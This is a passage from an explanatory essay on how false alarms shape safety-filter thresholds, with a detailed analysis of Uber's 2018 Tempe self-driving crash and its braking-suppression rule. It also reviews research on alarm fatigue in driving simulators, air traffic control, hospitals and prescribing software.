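In the example, the operator either keeps the filter or switches it off. Researchers have also modelled alarms that people keep receiving but may not follow.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an alarm and the person watching it as two detectors with partly overlapping information. Designers usually choose the setting that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that a different setting is best for the alarm and the person together, and that it depends on the person's workload. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, their model shows that the pair may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

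In weather forecasting, the usual model compares the cost of protecting against a storm with the loss from being caught unprepared, and assumes people act on every warning. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) instead lets the share of people who comply depend on the forecaster's warning threshold, because the threshold determines how many false alarms they get. Forecasters can make their forecasts more valuable by allowing for this when they choose the threshold.

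Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, modelled an agency that repeatedly warns of the same type of danger, as the World Health Organization does with pandemics. People's response depends on how accurate they believe the agency's information is, so when deciding whether to warn, the agency has to balance getting the right response today against protecting its reputation for accuracy.

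In all three models, the right threshold depends on more than the alarm itself, but for different reasons. In Sorkin and Woods's model, the person has limited attention and some information of their own. In Roulston and Smith's, people comply less when there are more false alarms, and in the model by Alizamir and colleagues, the agency has a reputation to lose. Switching a filter off is more drastic than the responses in these models, because the operator then gets no later warnings that could restore their trust.

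Partial compliance could reduce a filter's value almost as much as switching it off. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) reports that about 90 percent of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true. If A and B only gave warnings and operators behaved this way, they would act on about one in 1,000 of A's warnings and one in 110 of B's. A would then prevent about 20 in harm per 100,000 cases instead of 19,800, and B would prevent about 160. People probably don't match probabilities this closely when nearly every alarm is false, but the comparison shows that a detection rate alone is a poor measure of how much harm a warning-only filter prevents.

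The cockpit study, by contrast, found that pilots did better with an alert that produced four false alarms for every miss, and concluded that systems prone to misses appear to hurt performance. This is a reason not to loosen filters automatically. But B, the looser filter in the example, produces 1,000 false positives for every miss, and A produces 100,000, so the finding is weak evidence about either filter.

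### How far to trust the numbers

The case for A over B depends on the assumed base rate. If there were one hazard in 200,000 cases instead of one in 100,000, A and B would be equally good for society, at 8,900 each per 100,000 cases. If hazards were rarer still, B would be better even if nobody switched a filter off. Estimating the base rate that closely takes a lot of data. A log of a million cases would contain about ten hazards on average, but could easily contain five or fifteen by chance. Part of the disagreement between a designer who wants A and an operator who wants B could therefore be an honest disagreement about the base rate, which neither of them knows.

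Operators have even less evidence. Someone who has handled 100,000 cases with filter A has had about 1,000 needless interventions and has a 37 percent chance of never having met a hazard. *Warning* (2026), a paper on why warnings can backfire, starts from the observation that people who learn from experience are not sensitive enough to rare outcomes. An operator who bears the full harm of a miss but thinks hazards are 25 times rarer than they are will have a threshold of 125, the same as an operator who bears 4 percent of the harm and has the base rate right. An outside observer could not tell them apart. Better information might persuade the first operator to keep the filter, but it would not help with the second, who already knows the base rate.

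Botzer and colleagues tested how well people set thresholds when they do know how common faults are and what each mistake costs. In the first of their two experiments, 72 industrial engineering students adjusted the threshold of a warning light that flagged faulty products, and were paid according to their results. They tended to move the threshold in the right direction, but not far enough.

The researchers also modelled the choices of students who could see what share of the light's signals would be right at each setting. These students seemed to want that share to stay above about 80 percent. For faults rarer than about one in 1,000, the model predicts extremely high thresholds that catch very few faults. In the example, for 80 percent of its blocks to be right, a filter would have to catch hazards at about 400,000 times the rate at which it blocks harmless cases, compared with 900 times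 for B. But faults in the experiments were never rarer than 15 percent, and the researchers say the prediction for rare faults still needs to be tested.

Meyer and Sheridan (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* by analysing what a user would need to know to choose the right setting. Users often cannot find that setting because they react strongly to false positives and have trouble collecting the information they need.

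The burden of a false positive can also change over time. Smith and Zhang describe a pilot test in which drivers who kept a car for a week got about 10 alerts per 100 miles and rated false ones as fairly infrequent. The field-test drivers got fewer than half as many alerts over a much longer period and were more negative. Smith and Zhang suggest that the novelty wore off. If so, a short trial will underestimate the burden that leads people to switch a filter off. The operator would keep B even if each false positive were seven times as burdensome.

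The operator's share of the harm depends on laws and contracts, which governments and companies can change. If liability or insurance raised that share from 4 percent to just over 5 percent, the operator would keep A. The share would have to reach 50 percent before the operator preferred A to B. A regulator can also require the filter to stay on, as the US braking standard largely does.

### Should the operator's preference set the limit?

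Choosing B because operators would switch A off rewards them for being willing to do so. Operators have no reason to change while other people, who have no say, bear 96 percent of the harm, and a designer who gives way accepts that arrangement. In 100 million cases there would be about 1,000 hazards, of which A would miss 10 and B would miss 100. Operators who learn that switching off a strict filter gets them a looser one may switch off the next one too.

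This is a good reason to change the operator's share of the harm as well as the threshold. It is a weaker reason to install filter A while that share stays at 4 percent, because the operator would turn it off and all 1,000 hazards would get through.

A designer who takes account of the operator only needs a filter the operator will keep. The objection also wrongly assumes that it must be the filter the operator would choose. Suppose filter C catches 96 percent of hazards and intervenes in 0.5 percent of harmless cases. For the operator, it prevents 768 in harm and costs 500, so they are better off with C than with no filter, though they would be better off still with B and may complain. C is worth 18,700 to society, only 100 less than A, so the designer gives up far less by installing C than by installing B.

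This works only if the operator cannot adjust the filter or switch to a competitor's looser one. Anyone given a sensitivity slider would move it from C towards B, or past it. Botzer and colleagues recommend that, where possible, a system set its threshold automatically from a model of the costs and probabilities.

C also leaves less room for error in estimating how much of the harm the operator bears. An operator would switch off C if they bore less than 2.6 percent of the harm of a miss, but would switch off B only if they bore less than about 0.6 percent. If more than about one operator in 23 falls between those two figures, B prevents more harm than C.

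## What part did false alarms play in the 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash?

A developer can weaken a filter before any customer complains about false alarms, as Uber did with the self-driving system it was testing in Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe. The car's sensors had picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, under a rule that Uber had written because of false alarms.

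The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software did all the driving on a mapped 11.2-mile loop, while an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB calls this employee the vehicle operator, though most people would say "safety driver".

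### How the software lost track of her

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted where an object would go from a typical goal for that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along the lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as standing still.

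Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. This mattered because Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing there. It could predict a crossing only by tracking someone's movement while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
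|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
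| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path: emergency, braking withheld |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path: alert sounds |

The software tracked an object in the road for 4.4 seconds without predicting a collision. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated the object as stationary and planned to steer around it to the right. But Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, and 0.3 seconds later there was no room to pass.

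The software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. Uber trained its drivers for such encounters, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The NTSB's account does not connect this flaw in the software with false alarms. It was a failure of discrimination, and it had used up most of the available time before the rule about false alarms took effect.

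### What "action suppression" did

Uber called the rule action suppression. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, sets out how it worked. The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which braking builds up, and at 5 m/s³ a car needs 1.4 seconds to get from no braking to 7 m/s². In an emergency, the software went through these steps:

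1. It withheld its planned braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. The car gave the driver no alert.
2. If the hazard was still there after the second, and braking within both limits could avoid the collision, the car braked, up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits could not avoid the collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

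Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the unfinished software perform extreme manoeuvres. If the hazard was real, the safety driver was supposed to notice and act.

Together, the steps would stop the car from ever braking hard for a real obstacle that stayed in its way, which is a harsher restriction than a one-second delay. By definition, an emergency already needed more braking than the limits allowed, and after another second at the same speed it would need even more. The car could therefore reach the second step and brake hard only if the situation had eased in the meantime, perhaps because a vehicle ahead had moved off.

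In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the last 22 metres during the one second of suppression. When suppression ended, the alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown, which may or may not have started before the driver touched the wheel. She began steering 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB was fairly lenient about the delay, accepting that suppressing an action for a moment "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where errors are expected. Its formal finding was instead that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

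The NTSB reports Uber's reason but gives no count of false alarms, so it is unclear how bad they were. Uber's concern is plausible, though. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether any of these followed needless braking, but a car that brakes hard for no reason is clearly more likely to be hit from behind. A false positive from Uber's software could have injured someone. Even so, the harm was divided in much the way that leads operators to prefer a loose filter, because needless stops would have troubled Uber and the drivers around its cars, while the miss killed a pedestrian.

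### Why Volvo's own braking was off

The Volvo came with a separate factory-installed safety filter, a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's cars turned it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Many accounts say Uber did this because the Volvo system braked erratically. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to reduce "erratic behavior", and MIT Technology Review gave the same reason. If these accounts were right, this would be a simple case of a company switching off a filter because of its false positives.

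The phrase "erratic vehicle behavior" comes from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which the agency released in May 2018 with a notice that it would supplement or correct the information later. According to Urbanism Next's database entry on the report, the self-driving system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, and Uber said emergency braking manoeuvres were not enabled under computer control, to reduce the potential for such behaviour. This was Uber's own system. The NTSB mentioned the Volvo functions separately, and Shop Owner's *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report On Fatal Crash Involving Pedestrian, Uber Test Vehicle* says they were disabled only when the car was in computer control mode. A reader could easily confuse the two because carmakers use "emergency braking" as the name of a feature like Volvo's.

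The final report changed the 1.3 seconds to 1.2 and replaced the simple statement that emergency braking was not enabled with a description of the more complicated rules for action suppression.

Both companies gave the NTSB two technical reasons for disabling the Volvo system. The Volvo radars and Uber's radars operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to prioritize the commands if both systems called for braking at once. Radar interference could have produced false detections, but the remedy for that is to separate the radars, and this reason still differs from a complaint that Volvo's filter braked too often.

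IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written when the NTSB published its documents in 2019, explains the radar correctly. But it says that action suppression alerted the safety driver while holding back the brakes. According to the NTSB, the alert came only after the one-second suppression period ended.

According to Uber, false alarms were the reason for the delay in its filter, but they do not explain the removal of Volvo's. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing everything it could do, and that in some respects Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system. Unlike Volvo's filter, Uber's would not brake to soften a crash.

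### Would harder braking have saved her?

NTSB records show that the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) when the software recognised the emergency, 40.5 mph a second later and 39.0 mph just before impact. From these speeds, the car was about 22.3 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began, though this is a rough calculation that the agency itself did not make.

Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. Suppose it had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the brakes had responded instantly, and Herzberg had stayed where she was hit. With steady braking, the square of the impact speed equals the square of the starting speed minus twice the deceleration times the distance. At 7 m/s², that is 372 − 312 = 60, so the car would have hit her at 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph.

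| Braking that starts 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once | None: stops with under 2 m to spare |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |

The first row is a best case because real brakes take time to build up pressure. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would hit at about 14 mph instead of narrowly stopping.

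The third row uses Uber's own limits on braking and jerk. The jerk limit is so tight that the car would have reached Herzberg before its braking got to the 7 m/s² limit. If Uber had removed the one-second delay and let the car brake to make an unavoidable crash less severe, but kept both limits, the car would have hit her only about 4 mph slower than it did. If Uber had removed only the delay, the car would not have braked hard at all, because no braking within the limits could have avoided the collision. It would have gone straight to the alert and gradual slowdown.

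Action suppression therefore caused harm in combination with the other rules. Uber said it added the delay because of false alarms. The limits and the rule against braking only to soften an impact were probably also meant to avoid violent manoeuvres, but that is an inference.

An outside estimate made soon after the crash gives a higher impact speed. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, as saying that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the 1.3 seconds available, which would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving. That is a deceleration of about 6.5 m/s². But a braking car takes longer than 1.3 seconds to cover the same distance, so it has more time to slow down. Braking at that rate over the whole distance gives an impact speed near 17 mph.

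Braking also gives a pedestrian more time to get clear. A car braking at 7 m/s² would have reached the point of impact about 0.45 seconds later than the real one did, and at an ordinary walking pace Herzberg would have moved about 0.6 metres further in that time. The damage was slightly towards the passenger side of the car's front, the side she was walking towards, so some of the impacts in the table might have been glancing blows or near misses.

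Volvo simulated the crash for the NTSB with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming that its sensors worked ideally and the driver did nothing. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

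These results are probably somewhat flattering, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, which is generous for a dark street. According to the NTSB, the pedestrian braking worked only up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster. The NTSB also says the system could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from more than 43 mph to under 10 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, tested a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the speed of the Tempe crash, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This supports the more modest claim that Volvo's braking would at least have made the crash much less severe.

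Better perception would have helped more than any change to the braking rules. By the same rough method, the software would have had to recognise the danger about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop within Uber's limits. At that point it classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

Uber later replayed the crash in a simulation using its September 2018 software, which allowed for people crossing between crosswalks and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. According to Uber, the new software identified the victim as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car could then have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary, without entering an emergency or starting action suppression. However, Uber was testing its own product and already knew about the crash.

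### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions neither false alarms nor action suppression. The first cause it lists is the safety driver's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked there 23 times. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her record events, but the tablet's data showed no such activity at that time.

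The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same car slowly along the road could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

The NTSB treated the driver's behaviour as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB also listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it traced to a weak safety culture: poor assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of its drivers, and no adequate measures against complacency. It also named as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's insufficient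 oversight of testing.

The false-alarm rule still mattered despite these findings, because it depended on the driver. Uber's engineers held back the brakes on the assumption that an alert person would act in any real emergency, which made the driver's attention more important. But Uber was also reducing human oversight. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. After a tablet simplified the recording, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

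Uber also had reason to doubt that a lone driver would stay alert. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the driver-facing cameras, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage before the crash.

Each of these decisions had some justification. The delay prevented some emergency responses to false alarms, switching off Volvo's system avoided a conflict between radars, and the tablet made the second person seem unnecessary. Together they left one distracted person as the only protection against a software failure. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no background in safety management. Probably nobody had the job of considering the decisions together.

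It is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to false alarms, because any one of several changes would probably have prevented Herzberg's death or made it less likely. These include an attentive driver, software that kept her earlier positions, Volvo's braking, and immediate full braking by Uber's software. Removing the well-known one-second delay alone would have changed almost nothing. Removing the whole set of emergency rules would have made much more difference, though even with full-force braking the outcome would have been close.

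One crash also cannot show whether the delay was a bad decision when Uber made it. On other days the delay may have stopped the car from braking hard for no reason, and perhaps prevented some rear-end collisions. A fair judgement would need the number of false emergencies and the number of real ones, and the NTSB investigation covers only one real emergency. The company's own explanation and its software's records do establish that a developer can weaken a filter because of false positives, and that the weakened filter can then delay braking when a person is in the road. They do not establish how often this happens elsewhere.

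### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had changed nearly everything the NTSB criticised.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | None |
| Hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash | No | Yes |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
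| Volvo's warning and braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Object's earlier positions when its class changes | Discarded | Kept |
| Crossing between crosswalks as a pedestrian's goal | No | Yes |
| Staff in the car | One | Two |
| Check on the driver's attention | Recorded video, rarely reviewed | Camera that sounds a chime and reports to a supervisor |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

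Uber solved the radar problem by moving its own radars to another frequency, and it worked out with Volvo which system should have priority when both triggered braking. So both problems had been fixable, at least by a company willing to spend some months on them before putting cars back on the road.

The new jerk limit would have made a difference in Tempe only together with the other two changes to the emergency rules, which removed the delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. With all three changes, braking would have built up at 20 m/s³ to the same maximum of 7 m/s², and the rough calculation gives an impact at about 23 mph. With the other two changes but the old jerk limit, it gives 35 mph. The company also set up an independent safety department and began to introduce a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four to five years.

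Uber removed the delay in stages, first cutting it to less than a second and testing the effect. If the delay had been suppressing many false alarms, removing it should have caused more needless hard braking. Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no such increase.

That is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because it is the company's own statement and covers only speeds up to 25 mph on a short loop. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, so the software should have fewer doubtful cases to judge at the lower speed. Uber also improved its predictions at the same time, which may have removed many of the false alarms that the delay was meant to catch. Uber could have lowered the speed and put a second person in the car before the crash, since neither change needed new technology.

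## Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Uber weakened its filter by changing the software, but when a filter only warns, people can weaken it by responding late or not at all. Researchers have looked for this in driving simulators, air traffic control and hospitals, and in 2026 a developer of AI coding agents also published data on it. False alarms usually do make people respond more slowly or less often. The effect is much weaker when people can see why an alarm sounded or can check the danger for themselves, and some of what looks like ignoring warnings is sensible.

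### A driving-simulator experiment

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested two kinds of unwarranted warning on 64 drivers aged 20 to 35. They call a warning unnecessary if the driver can see what set it off but does not need it, as when a parking car straightens up at the kerb, and false if it seems to come at random. No collision was imminent in either case, so both are false alarms by the usual definition.

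Each driver spent about 27 minutes on a simulated city road at 35 mph and met 17 events. Twelve needed no response. For example, an oversized vehicle drifted into the driver's lane and moved back, or a car ahead slowed gently to turn right. Four began the same way, but the driver then had to brake or steer to avoid a crash. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out. Lees and Lee assigned 16 drivers to each of four conditions, and half of each group also searched for phrases on a touchscreen for extra pay. The drivers rated their trust in their warning system from 1 to 5.

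| System | When it sounded | Precision | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | At the 5 dangerous events | 100% | 3.3 |
| Unnecessary alarms | At the 5 dangerous events and the 12 harmless ones | 29% | 3.8 |
| False alarms | At the 5 dangerous events, and 12 times about 100 metres before or after a harmless one | 29% | 2.5 |
| None | Never | – | – |

Drivers braked at 82 percent of the unnecessary alarms and 35 percent of the false ones. This difference is unsurprising because only the unnecessary alarms came with a vehicle to brake for. But drivers who got unnecessary alarms braked more often at the harmless events than drivers who got no alarm at the same events, so the sound itself had some effect.

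The four slower dangerous events are a better test, because all three systems gave the same correct warning. The two faulty systems had the same precision but affected drivers in opposite ways. Drivers who had been getting unnecessary alarms braked most often. Drivers who had been getting false alarms slowed down less than those with either of the other systems and swerved more, much like the drivers with no warnings.

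Drivers trusted the system with false alarms less than either of the others. The difference between 3.8 for unnecessary alarms and 3.3 for the accurate system is less well supported, and Lees and Lee treat those two as similar. Their explanation is that drivers can learn how the system works from an unnecessary alarm but not from a random one.

Among the distracted drivers, all three groups with warnings, including the one whose system gave false alarms, released the accelerator sooner than the group without warnings. The type of system made no measurable difference when the parked car pulled out, and crashes were rare and evenly spread across the groups.

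With 16 drivers per system, the experiment could detect only large effects. False alarms were also far more frequent than on the road. Twelve in about 16 miles is roughly 170 times the 0.45 per 100 miles that Lees and Lee cite from a field test. The experiment's 27 minutes were too short to show whether people tire of unnecessary alarms, as Lees and Lee think they may.

They also propose a finer classification than the one they tested. It sorts alarms into eight types by whether the designer intended the alarm, whether the driver can understand it and whether it is useful. The Honda owner whose car braked for a plastic bag could see the cause, but no designer intended a car to stop for a bag. Lees and Lee expect alarms of that type to help people understand the system but damage its credibility, though their experiment did not include any.

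### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

Compliance with a warning system means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance on it means taking no precautions while it is silent. The distinction grew out of a 2001 experiment that Meyer reported in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*. Students inspected items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning light whose accuracy varied between groups. They partly adjusted to its accuracy, but those with a worthless light kept responding to it throughout the experiment. Meyer later developed the distinction into a general framework in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

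In principle, compliance (acting on a warning) should depend on precision, and reliance (relaxing when there is no warning) should depend on how often silence is right. Suppose filter A from the rare-hazard example only gave warnings. Just one warning in 1,000 would be right, but when the filter was silent, the chance of a hazard would be about one in 10 million. A rational person could therefore doubt every warning and still relax whenever there was none.

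In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the needle left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. In three of the four groups, a synthesized voice also announced these failures, and those students knew whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

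| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Failures missed | Response time after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alert) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms still responded to 93 percent of its correct alerts, but they took about four times as long as students with a perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid. They also acted on 35 percent of the false alarms. Dixon and colleagues conclude that the students were checking the gauge before they answered. The extra 1.3-second delay was harmless in the laboratory, but a car at 20 m/s covers 26 metres in that time.

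False alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But before any alert in a trial, their joystick error was at least 85 percent higher than that of students with no aid or a perfect one, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Students whose aid missed failures also paid less attention to the joystick task, but they still responded immediately to its rare alerts.

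Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lead people to decide the whole system is faulty, because people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss. They also acknowledge that the extra interruptions may simply have been distracting. Each group had only eight students, and one group lost a member whose joystick results were unusually poor.

In the cockpit study *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots also complied less as the traffic alert became more prone to false alarms, but their simulated flying improved, whereas the students at the gauge did worse on their other task. One possible reason is that the pilots stopped attending to the alerts and had more attention for flying, while the students at the gauge kept checking.

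### Air traffic controllers

If these results applied everywhere, air traffic controllers should be among the worst affected, because many of the conflict alerts warning them that two aircraft are likely to come too close are false. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used aircraft tracks to examine 495 alerts and see whether and when the controller had changed an aircraft's course. They found that 45 percent of the alerts were false, with rates from 28 to 58 percent.

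The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore real alerts or respond to them late because of earlier false ones, but did not find it. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but there was no evidence that those alerts were real or that controllers there responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper covering five facilities, gives nearly the same figures. It also reports that aircraft did not come too close together more often where false alerts were more common.

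Controllers often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded, which probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory results. Controllers watch the traffic continuously and treat the alert as a backup. Dixon's students had a gauge that was hard to read, and half of Lees and Lee's drivers were looking at a touch-screen. When two flight paths were hard to picture, controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less.

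False alerts were also less common than in many other settings, since more than half of the alerts were real. The comparison between centres was observational, so differences in traffic and staffing could hide a modest effect.

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li describe a far worse system in West African upper airspace. It produced 315 conflict alerts between January and November 2023, and three experienced controllers judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases, the system had compared an aircraft with its own duplicate on the screen because the aircraft's radar position did not match the position it broadcast. In another 29, there was no aircraft.

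Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them. The other seven said they simply suppressed them because there were so many. Nobody recorded an incident, and the controllers had other working alerts that showed them conflicts further ahead. But only two of the alerts in 11 months were real, so a dangerous habit of suppressing them could go unnoticed for years.

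False alerts are also hard to count accurately when the count depends on how people responded to them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded, so they could have counted a real alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it.

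### Hospital monitors

Monitors in intensive care sound much more often than conflict alerts. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, published in August 2026, cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 1.8 minutes, and says that over 80 percent need no action. Other recent publications give a range:

- An August 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reports that 72 to 99 percent of alarms were irrelevant or needed no action in earlier observational studies, and up to 94 percent in more recent syntheses.
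- *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, from June 2026, puts the share that need intervention at 10 to 20 percent.
- *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, from May 2025, says that fewer than 23 percent are actionable.

These publications are new, but their figures come from older studies, so they do not show whether hospitals have improved. The figures also do not measure false positives exactly. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if it requires someone to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract deterioration. If a patient's oxygen level falls below the limit for a few seconds and recovers on its own, the alarm is correct but not actionable.

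The June 2026 review describes the main danger as conditioned inattention, in which staff assume, without consciously dismissing an alarm, that it does not matter. Staff report a similar effect. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 staff in São Paulo in 2024, found that 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. Seventeen of the 92 had experienced an adverse event related to an alarm.

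Nurses on a children's ward in Malawi ignored monitors because they could not tell real alarms from false ones, according to *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025). They also set alarm limits very high or very low, or turned the alarm off. This is stronger evidence than opinions about attention because researchers recorded what the nurses did. A parent in the same study described calling a nurse to give a child more oxygen after the alarm showed a reading of 89, so the alarms sometimes worked.

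The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, described a patient with a head injury whose monitor raised alarms for an hour before staff responded. By then he had stopped breathing, and the lack of oxygen caused irreversible brain damage. Several days later, doctors withdrew life support and he died. The organisation's database contained 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. Eighty of the patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay.

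Those 80 deaths do not measure alert fatigue. The patient-safety organisation ECRI (2013) noted that hospitals underreport such events, and the Joint Commission's chief medical officer told KFF Health News, in *Sounding An Alarm On Alarms*, that the database might hold only a small portion of them. But the broad category "alarm-related" covers falls, delayed treatment, ventilator problems and medication errors, and an alarm that was inaudible or set wrongly could contribute to any of these without alert fatigue.

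### When is it right to override an alert?

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, wrong doses and drugs that interact badly, but doctors dismiss most of these warnings. A December 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, reports that override rates for drug-interaction alerts range from 49 to 96 percent across health systems, with a median of 87 percent. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) says that override rates can exceed 90 percent and that false allergy alerts can make overriding a habit.

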